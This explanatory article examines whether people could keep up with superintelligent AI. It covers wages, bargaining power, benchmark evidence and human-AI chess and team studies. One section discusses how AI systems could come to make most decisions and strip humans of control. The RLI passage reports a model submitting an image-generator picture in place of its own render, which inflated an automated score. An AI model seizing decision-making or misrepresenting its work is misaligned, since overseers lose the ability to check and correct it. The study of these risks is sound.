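# Superintelligence and the intelligence gap: what it would mean for wages, bargaining and control of the economy

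## What does it mean to say that people could not keep up with superintelligent AI?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best people in virtually every domain. Nobody has built it. Some researchers and campaigners argue that if somebody did, human workers could not keep up with it and would then lose their pay, their bargaining power and eventually their ability to oversee the economy. The argument begins with computer science (how far ahead of people a machine could get), moves to economics (what happens to the price of work that a machine can do) and ends with politics.

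### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence gap

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect much smarter than the best human brains, and argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Many writers still use that definition.

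Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower standard than superintelligence, is AI that can do all the economically valuable work that people do. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), however, uses AGI for a system at roughly the median human level and superintelligence (often shortened to ASI) for one with superhuman ability across virtually all tasks. It describes a continuum between the two, with no exact threshold.

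Bostrom's definition of superintelligence concerns thinking, while the definition of AGI concerns work, much of which is physical, such as lifting, driving or holding a patient's arm still. A superintelligence without machinery could design a roof but not lay it. An AGI could do every job in the economy competently without being brilliant at any of them.

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) studies an economy with AGI, which he defines as the knowledge of how to turn compute into every type of useful work. Compute means the computing resources that AI runs on, which are limited at any moment and which firms pay to use. In a footnote, he sets superintelligence aside as a different concept, an AGI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. His model requires only that some finite amount of compute can reproduce what a person does, not that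 a machine can do anything better than a person. Much of the economic worry about superintelligence would therefore already apply to less capable AI.

Bostrom distinguishes three forms that superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing intellect. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines the third form, quality superintelligence, as at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. The usual comparison is with other animals, which could not do algebra no matter how many there were or how fast they thought. The intelligence gap between AI and people likewise consists of differences in quality of work, speed, and the number of copies that can run at once.

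A system can be ahead in speed, quantity or quality and behind in another of the three. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. To extend the example, suppose a factory makes 5,000 bland cakes a day and a pastry cook makes six much better ones, and each cake takes forty minutes to bake in either place. The factory is far ahead in quantity, level in speed and behind in quality. A supermarket chain would choose the factory, but the factory's volume is no help to a couple who want one excellent wedding cake.

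Mental work shows the same unevenness. According to the reading-group summary, someone who searches the internet at ten times normal speed finds a given fact ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. Companies and governments have many people but are notably slower than the individuals inside them. How much extra copies of an AI help depends on coordination, meaning how well workers, human or AI, stay productive together as their number grows.

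Two points in Bostrom's chapter make the gap look larger. Digital components run about ten million times faster than neurons, and each form of superintelligence could in time produce the others, because a system that was only faster could use its extra time to research better systems. But the speed figure describes components and is a poor guide to how quickly work gets finished, since much work has to wait for an oven, a laboratory culture or a planning office.

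### Who makes the claim, and in what words

Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), he writes that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people, hold enormous quantities of data "in mind" at once, and form groups larger and more effective than any collection of humans. He thinks a full AGI, one that combined autonomy, generality and high capability, would already let digital systems replace people wholesale.

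His institute, the Future of Life Institute, turned this worry into a petition, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. By a later count, it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The phrase "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" appears in the paragraph of context above the statement, in a list of concerns that also includes human extinction. The sentence that people signed does not mention the economy, so a signature shows support for a prohibition but doesn't show whether fear for wages was a reason.

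On 13 July 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released a four-sentence warning with more than 200 signatories, 16 of them Nobel laureates. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced it in *We Must Act Now* (2026). Within two days it had about 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories do not use the word superintelligence, but they say that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", that the change could exceed the Industrial Revolution in a vastly shorter time, and that the risks include large-scale job displacement. Korinek, who is on leave from the University of Virginia at the AI company Anthropic, explained the urgency by saying that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have a few years to adapt to AI.

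"Could not keep up" has at least two meanings. For Aguirre, it means that workers could not compete with machines that are better than they are. Korinek means that institutions could not keep pace with change, which could happen to a country even with AI well short of superintelligence, because retraining and legislation take longer than software updates. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu signed both texts. He objects to the aim itself, and told critics of the July statement that the current focus on AGI is "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work".

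Some critics, such as John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, grant that AI might have big effects and could carry risks. Cochrane, whom Axios quotes, objects to policymakers steering AI before they understand it, and he is glad that nobody steered the steam engine. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* survey from the month before the statement, in which half of 16 leading economists foresaw no net change in jobs from AI, five foresaw net losses and three net growth. The sample is small, and forecasts about AI in general are weak evidence about a machine that can do everything.

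### How wages come about

The claim that work "loses its price" requires an account of where that price comes from. The standard account starts with the marginal product, the extra output that one more hour of work adds.

A bakery might earn, after paying for flour and fuel, $40 an hour with one baker, $70 with two, $90 with three and $102 with four. The third baker adds $20 an hour, and in a competitive market she earns roughly that. At a wage of $25 the owner would do better without her, and at $14 a rival bakery where an extra baker also adds about $20 would gain by offering her more. Because the three bakers are interchangeable, all of them earn $20. Wages then take $60 of every $90, and the remaining $30 goes to whoever owns the ovens and the building. Economists call the part of national income paid as wages the labour share.

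Competition is sometimes weaker. Suppose the town has only one bakery, and the baker's best alternative is a supermarket job at $15. That job is her outside option, meaning what a person gets if they make no deal. The lowest wage she will accept is now $15, and the most the owner will pay is still $20. Where they settle in that range depends on how badly each would fare if the talks failed.

If a machine can do an hour of a baker's work for $12, the owner has no reason to pay a person more than that, and the baker leaves for the supermarket. She is $5 an hour worse off than at the competitive wage, but the harm is limited because other employers still need her. If the supermarket installs the same machine, her outside option falls too. To say that people could not keep up with superintelligent AI is to assume that no employer would still need her.

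The labour share can also change while wages stay the same. If machines elsewhere in the business raised its hourly earnings from $90 to $600 while the three bakers still earned $20 each, wages would fall from two thirds of the total to a tenth. People who say that AI will make human labour "worthless" sometimes mean that wages will fall and sometimes only that labour's share of income will.

### The claim in four steps

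Spelled out, the argument that people could not keep up runs:

1. AI outperforms people at all work.
2. Human work then loses its price.
3. People then lose bargaining power.
4. People can no longer oversee economic systems.

Each can fail separately, and a defender needs all of them to get from a clever machine to a population without influence.

The opening premise depends on the word "all". Economists who expect work to adapt often think of a job as a bundle of tasks, an approach that David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane applied to computers in 2003. When a machine takes over some tasks, people move to the rest. This reasoning still holds if a machine is better at most tasks. Hardin, in the Future of Life Institute's press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all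 humans at *most* cognitive tasks, which appears to leave some for people. The statement's own context paragraph has "essentially all". Restrepo goes further and supposes that, with enough compute, AI could do even work that seems to need a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that equals the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and he doubts that anyone would insist on a human instead. This is persuasive for treatment but less so for work where the customer wants a person, and Restrepo himself thinks people may keep doing live performance and hospitality.

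Human work could still earn a wage even if AI could do everything. Compute is scarce, so a person who saves some of it is worth paying. People may also keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, meaning they give up less of other things to do them, even if machines are better at every job. Restrepo concludes that AGI changes the value of human skills without making them obsolete. In his model, average wages are higher than before AGI, provided that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Yet labour's share of income tends to zero, because the income from compute keeps growing and the value of human work does not.

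*Organizing Intelligence*, by Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) of Google DeepMind, reaches a more mixed result by modeling an economy of fourteen workers. The paper introduces an AI that is better than every worker at both productive tasks and coordination. In a small market, the specialists keep their jobs, while the people whose skill was coordinating others become unemployed. Imas and colleagues limit this result to AI around the threshold of superintelligence. They do not follow human employment as AI improves further, where the claim that people could not keep up would matter most. They present their cases as consequences of the model's assumptions, not as forecasts.

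Workers could lose their bargaining power even if their wages held up. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that in an AGI world nobody would miss them. A strike would then do an employer little harm, even if the workers had been well paid. People also have leverage as owners and voters, and Restrepo mentions two ways to spread the gains: a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing out its returns. His model leaves open the political question of whether people without economic leverage could get such a policy adopted or keep it.

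Oversight means being able to understand what a system does, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. It does not depend on wages, since a firm could pay its staff well and still hand its decisions to machines because they decide faster. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, by AI Impacts, describes how AI systems could come to make most decisions, so that humans lose control of the future ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). This could happen without superintelligence, because the systems may think better than people or may only be faster or cheaper. The main objection, which AI Impacts also gives, is that people already own software that is far better than they are at many things and in some sense makes decisions, and this has not generally disempowered them.

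Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote in 2014 that direct human control becomes harder once machines do nearly all productive work, including management, investment and the design of new machines. Most of the software the objection cites does a job that a person chose and whose results a person can check, so its record is weaker evidence about an economy in which machines also choose the jobs and check the results.

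## How far ahead of people are AI systems today?

By late 2026 no AI system outperformed people at every kind of work. The leading models could answer nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems that few mathematicians could solve, but the best of them failed more than half of a set of ordinary freelance projects. How far ahead a model is depends on the kind of work, how long it takes, and how well several copies of the model can share it.

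### The length of task that models complete

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, runs the best-known measurement. Its researchers time skilled people on a suite of tasks, mostly in software, and then give AI models the same tasks. For each model, they fit a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

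In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Its older test suite had given 165 days. Over a year, the horizon would grow to about 6.9 times its length at the first rate and 4.6 times at the second. METR had changed its tasks and its testing software, and these changes alone raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%.

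By May 2026, METR did not have enough long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. It estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it could not measure reliably beyond that. When a model passes most of the longest tasks in a suite, the results show that its horizon is long but not how long. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published in November and warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

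According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

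Even in software, the time a task takes people may be a misleading measure of how hard it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

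The technology writer Ramez Naam raises a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues from data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their own companies that models complete much shorter tasks there than the benchmark suggests. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He attributes the gap to the choice of benchmark tasks, which a computer must be able to mark as passed or failed and which are tidier than most work. He has little evidence from Anthropic, which he says has not released equally detailed data.

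### Problems that experts set

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The best score in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 98% for its new model in *GPT-6 Astra*, and Epoch's own figure was 97.6%. The score measures how often the model's answers match those of the mathematicians who wrote the problems. It doesn't measure whether the model can choose a question worth asking, which takes up much of a research career, or explain to colleagues why a result is true.

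The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test requires almost no specialist knowledge. The player enters a small unfamiliar game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. On the same day it scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats the lower score as the like-for-like one, which is right for ranking models, though a customer would care more about what the whole system can do. Even the higher score only matches people on these games.

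### Paid professional work

For GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared an AI model's version with an expert's, without knowing which was which. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that its GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of these comparisons.

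The *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, from Scale Labs and the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, tests AI models on 240 projects from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. A model receives the client's brief and files and must deliver everything the freelancer delivered, such as an animated advertisement timed to a voiceover. Three trained evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. GPT-5.2, which matched or beat experts in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons, passed on 2.5% of the projects.

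Part of the difference is that RLI projects have more parts that must all be right. A GDPval task usually ends in one piece of work, while one RLI project requires a measured floor plan, several furniture layouts and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom, all good and consistent with each other. If a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each of ten parts right, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time. Scale Labs' analysis of early failures fits this. Reviewers found amateurish work in 45.6% of failed projects, missing or unfinished pieces in 35.7%, corrupt or wrong files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed between views, in 14.8%.

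On the RLI, however, projects that take people longer are not harder for AI. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that models' success if anything rose slightly with human working time. Models could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. METR's method, which assumes that longer tasks are harder, therefore does not carry over to freelance work in general. Models often fail because they are still clumsy at operating professional software.

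Scores on the RLI have since risen fast. The best model passed 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025 and 15.8% in July 2026. On 10 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3%, its Claude Opus 5.5 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The Center for AI Safety said that the score was doubling every three months and that AI might soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. Welingelichte Kringen points out that this is a forecast and that a percentage cannot keep doubling.

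The index also covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and it excludes physical labour, conversations with clients and any work that takes months to judge. Passing 41% of its projects therefore does not mean that an AI system can do 41% of remote jobs.

This kind of work is difficult to mark. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to agree with human evaluators on older models. On newer models, it gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators. In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a render of its own crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. Automated marking could easily inflate the newest models' scores the most.

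Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the RLI and a third test for Epoch. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not show that AI could do a whole digital profession. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then gave six models tasks that Epoch's employees do, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index of general capability. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch's staff knew exactly what they wanted from the work, but one small research organisation is a narrow sample of workplaces.

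AI's gains have been broader in less demanding text work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers on over 6,000 job tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They found that AI had improved gradually across most tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in ability on narrow groups of tasks. They included only tasks that a language model could in principle do as text, so their results don't show how much of the economy consists of other work.

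Manual work is the largest omission from all these tests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports results on RoboDojo, a benchmark in which the model controls a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, GPT-6 Astra 29.8%, and Fable 5.1, released ten weeks before Fable 5.2, 27.6%. These scores compare models with each other and give little indication of how they would do against an electrician or a nurse, who work with objects and patients that no simulation fully reproduces.

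### When the work takes longer

People also gain more from extra time than models do. In 2024, METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems that it gave to human experts and AI agents (models that can act on their own, for example by writing and running code). With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours they scored about half as high. This is probably because an agent can write and run a standard solution within minutes, while an expert spends the first hours reading the code and then keeps learning from failed attempts.

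The agents in that study date from 2024, and the crossover has probably moved since. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants tried to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that adapts a trained model), a task like one in RE-Bench. METR gave each participant eight hours of their own working time and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 as an assistant. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

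That is a large improvement between two models, but the pilot covered only one task and compared one assistant with another, so it does not show whether an expert working alone would still overtake a 2026 model within 32 hours. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment suggests that people keep some advantage in long research work. The company judged Fable 5.1 "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" in AI research and development. Anthropic has a commercial reason to praise its models, which makes this judgment more credible, but it also had a reason to rate the model low, because a high rating would have obliged it to take further safety measures.

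### What a hundred agents add to one

A firm with one capable agent can run a hundred copies of it, but they do not do a hundred times the work. In *Swarm scaling* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how output grows with the number of agents. If one agent produces 1 unit and N agents produce N^β units, the exponent β measures how well they coordinate. At β = 1, twice as many agents would produce twice as much. Ord's estimates of β run from 0.48 to 0.68.

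| Agents | Output if β = 0.48 | Output if β = 0.68 | Output if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.9 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 27.5 | 109.6 | 1,000 |

If every agent costs the same, a hundred agents would cost a firm a hundred times as much as one and produce 9 to 23 times the output, so each unit of output would cost roughly 4 to 11 times as much. Doubling the output would take about 2.8 times as many agents at the upper exponent and 4.2 times as many at the lower one.

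Other experiments also find diminishing returns. *Agensh* (2026) had teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents spend six hours rebuilding existing software. The rebuilt programs passed an average of 19.3% of tests with one agent, 20.7% with 8, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. On pandoc, a document converter, the share rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024, so the last eightfold increase in agents added about four percentage points. These figures do not give an exponent comparable to Ord's, because the share of tests passed is not a quantity of output and cannot exceed 100%.

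How well a group of AI agents performs depends partly on how they work together. In the simplest arrangement, many agents try a task separately and the best attempt is kept. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 20 such agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 would bring. Teams whose members worked together kept improving for longer as agents were added. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent raised the teams' score by 1.27%, compared with 0.64% for agents working separately. With a fixed budget of 100 agents, several medium-sized teams did better than either a single team of 100 or 100 agents working separately.

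Imas and colleagues, whose economic model makes coordination decisive for how large AI firms grow, cite a 2025 study in which adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on planning problems where each step depends on the one before. They also cite the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who credits less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to single agents that can work for a long time. This fits a remark in *Avalon-M1* (2026) that the gain from coordination shrinks as individual agents get stronger.

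The largest team of AI agents so far worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI ran around ten thousand agents at once to produce its announced solution. According to *Avalon-M1*, human researchers chose which version of the problem each group of agents received, moved agents between problems and passed insights from one group to another. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so there is no way to tell how much the additional agents contributed.

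None of these studies is strong enough to establish the exponent for large numbers of agents. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) fits similar curves to published results for one, four and sixteen agents, but warns against extending them to larger groups because three data points are too few to establish a law.

### Speed and copies

AI companies measure a model's speed in tokens per second. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, gives a speed of 103 tokens, or around 75 words, a second, while people speak two or three. But at that strongest setting, the model took almost four minutes to begin its answer and an average of 44 minutes to finish one of the company's test tasks, at a cost of $26.54 per task. Only one of the 73 models the company compared was slower.

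Customers can buy more speed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly, for $80 per million output tokens instead of $40.

An AI system can run as many copies at once, which no human organisation can easily match. Companies need months to hire a thousand people, while Fable 5.2 can direct a thousand agents as soon as someone pays for the compute. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes two Anthropic demonstrations. In one, more than 1,000 agents built a working prototype of an operating system in eight days. In the other, 1,000 agents took 30 hours to turn an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check.

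If every agent in the first demonstration ran around the clock, together they worked 192,000 hours, about as many as 96 people work in a year. Ord's exponents suggest that much of this effort was duplicated or wasted, and a company picked these projects to show its product at its best. Still, they show that a customer can buy a very large amount of machine effort for a week and then stop paying for it, which no employer can do with staff.

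### Why a single scale does not work

The abilities of AI models are much less closely linked than those of people, so a single figure, such as an IQ of 180 or a rating 500 points above the best human worker, would not describe well how far ahead they are. An IQ score places a person within a population, and it is informative because people who do well on one kind of reasoning test usually do well on others. GPT-6 Astra solved about 98% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, but it completed only about 21% of the freelance projects and scored 30% with the simulated robot. Nobody could have predicted the last two figures from the first.

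A chess rating turns results between players into numbers, so that a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76% of the available points in their games. This works because everyone plays the same game under the same rules. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) includes a chess-style rating, with the human freelancers fixed at 1,000. It was useful when nearly every model failed nearly every project, because evaluators could still judge which failure was closer to acceptable. But a single rating can't show how a system's lead over people changes with the length of the job. In RE-Bench, the agents were well above the experts after two hours and well below them after 32, so each length of job would need its own rating.

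The number of copies would complicate the comparison further, since a team's results depend on how many agents the budget allows and whether the work can be divided among them. Someone could still average all the scores, but they would first have to decide how much each kind of work should count. A homeowner who needs a bathroom drawn would choose different weights from a mathematician who needs a theorem proved.

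## What has happened to people in fields where machines already outperform them?

Chess is the best-recorded field in which machines have overtaken everyone. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match, and today's engines (chess-playing programs) are far stronger than any person. People still play without engines, and they also play in tournaments that allow them, which show whether a person working with a stronger engine plays better than the engine would alone.

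### Chess teams of people and engines

In freestyle chess tournaments, players may use an engine during the game, and a player who does is called a centaur. Some of the world's top players tried playing this way at León, Spain, between 1998 and 2002. The largest freestyle tournaments were eight online events between 2005 and 2008. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* describes one where three grandmasters, helped by computers and human colleagues, knocked out the opponents who relied mostly on a computer, but an outsider called ZackS won.

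*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances by teams in those eight events with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years, using Stockfish 4, an engine from 2013, to assess the moves. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choice of move, but they did slightly worse than the engines on two measures of how serious the mistakes were. This suggests that people helped the engines find the best move more often, but sometimes made a worse mistake than an engine would have.

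By 2014, chess players working with engines had only a small lead over engines playing alone. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reports on a tournament he directed, in which 30 invited players could decide before each round whether to play as centaurs, choosing moves with an engine's help, or leave the game to an engine. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had played 96 games against unaided engines, winning 24, drawing 59 and losing 13. They took 55.7% of the points, which corresponds to a lead of about 40 rating points. Luck may explain part of this lead, since two equally strong sides would split 37 decisive games at least this unevenly about one time in ten. The centaurs also had White, and so the first move, in 54 of the 96 games, and they scored 65% with White but only 44% with Black.

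Hardware also mattered. One private engine, running on unusually powerful computers, won 4, lost 4 and drew 22 of its 30 games against centaurs.

According to Nickel, a centaur could still decide how long to run the engine, have it search a critical line more deeply, compare several engines, and choose between moves that they rated as equal. But people also lost time operating the software and misread its output. In one game, Erdogan Günes could have won with a queen check, but his engines rated it as no better than a draw, and he trusted them. When Nickel later tested the position, one leading engine ran for 80 minutes before it showed any sign that the move was winning.

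*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compares the results of the same 112 people in three kinds of chess tournament between 2000 and 2017: ordinary chess; centaur chess, where players can consult an engine; and engine chess, where the program plays and the person only selects and tunes it. In ordinary chess, a player rated 183 points higher (one standard deviation in the sample) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win a game. With engines, this advantage almost disappeared. Draws rose from 39% of ordinary games to 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games.

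Some people kept an edge because they were good at working with engines. Krakowski and colleagues measured this skill from past results in centaur and engine tournaments, and found that it was unrelated, or even negatively related, to skill at ordinary chess. But the average player in the sample was rated slightly above 1,800, about the level of a decent club player, while the engines averaged 3,155. If the two rating scales were exactly comparable, such a player would expect to score about one point against the engine in 2,400 games. A club player's own judgment would therefore be expected to add little, and the result is weaker evidence about grandmasters.

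### Where the human stopped helping

In correspondence chess, players have days or weeks for each move and may use any engine. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) how the human contribution shrank. In 2017, he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a move that he thought of himself and the computer confirmed. People and engines had both missed it because it appears to lose a piece at shallow search depth.

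Edwards writes that neural-network engines have since removed most such chances. He thinks the main remaining hope is to manoeuvre for a very long time in positions with locked pawns. When he tried this in the championship final, he took 37 moves to make his opponent advance one pawn. The next step would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw.

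According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win one game in that championship and failed. He took the title with two wins and 14 draws. One win came from an opponent's clerical error, and the other from an opponent who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Only one of the tournament's remaining 120 games ended in an ordinary win.

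Draws now make up around 98% of games in many correspondence chess tournaments, as Nickel (2025) reports in *Not all draws are the same*. Organisers have begun testing a scoring system that gives three of the four points in a drawn game to the side with more material.

A draw rate of 98% shows that nobody is now enough better than their rivals at directing engines to win regularly. The new skill that Krakowski and colleagues found in data up to 2017 seems to have lost most of its value within a few years, at least at the top of correspondence chess. The people may still be contributing something, because chess between two flawless players probably ends in a draw, so when both sides are close to flawless even a useful contribution cannot change the result.

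Most paid work has no such ceiling. A legal brief or a bridge design can nearly always be improved, which leaves more room for a person to contribute.

### Teams outside chess

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI did it alone, and how well the two did it together. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If g is 0.5, the average score in the better group is at about the 69th percentile of the other.

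The human-AI teams beat people working alone by 0.64, but they fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Someone who cared only about the measured result would, on average, have done better to use the stronger of the two alone.

The average combines two opposite results. Teams of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

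Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same experimental design for several tasks, including recognising birds in pictures and spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. The last column below shows the accuracy the team could have reached if the person had always known whether to trust themselves or the AI, assuming the two made mistakes independently.

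| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together | With perfect choice of whom to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |

People came close to the best they could do on the bird task, but they made the AI's results worse on the review task, even though their own knowledge could in principle have improved them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it. The person had the final say in more than 95% of the systems they studied.

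Overruling a machine gets riskier as it improves. Suppose an AI gets 99 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a person reviewing them changes five. Even if those five include the AI's one mistake, the reviewer has corrected one decision and spoiled four, so accuracy falls from 99% to 96%. An engineer reviewing code written by a model that programs better than she does has a similar problem.

The experiments were not representative of work in general. About 85% of the comparisons involved choosing between fixed options, and there the teams fell short of the better performer by 0.27. About 10% involved creating something, such as text or an image, and there the teams came out ahead by 0.19. With only 34 comparisons, that gain could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest the results differ because creative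 tasks combine an idea, which a person may do better, with a lot of routine filling-in, which an AI can do.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, which produces text and images. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and the October 2026 edition draws 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the teams did worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The 2024 shortfall was 0.23, but the confidence intervals overlap, so there is no good evidence that teams have got worse. The two analyses have few studies in common, which makes it more credible that the pattern is real.

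Fewer than one in ten of the comparisons tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people but not whether the person was needed, which matters more to anyone deciding whether to keep paying that person.

The agents may have missed or misread studies, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. They also excluded studies that had not passed peer review. Peer review takes months or years, so most of the experiments probably used models well behind those of late 2026. If newer models are better than people on more tasks, the conditions under which teams do worse than the machine alone have become more common.

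### Dividing the work

Both reviews suggest that teams do better when the person and the AI take different parts of a job. The 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the 2026 review, teams that divided the work did better than other teams, measured against either people alone or the better performer. Dividing the work may not be the cause, since the experiments that did so may have differed in other ways.

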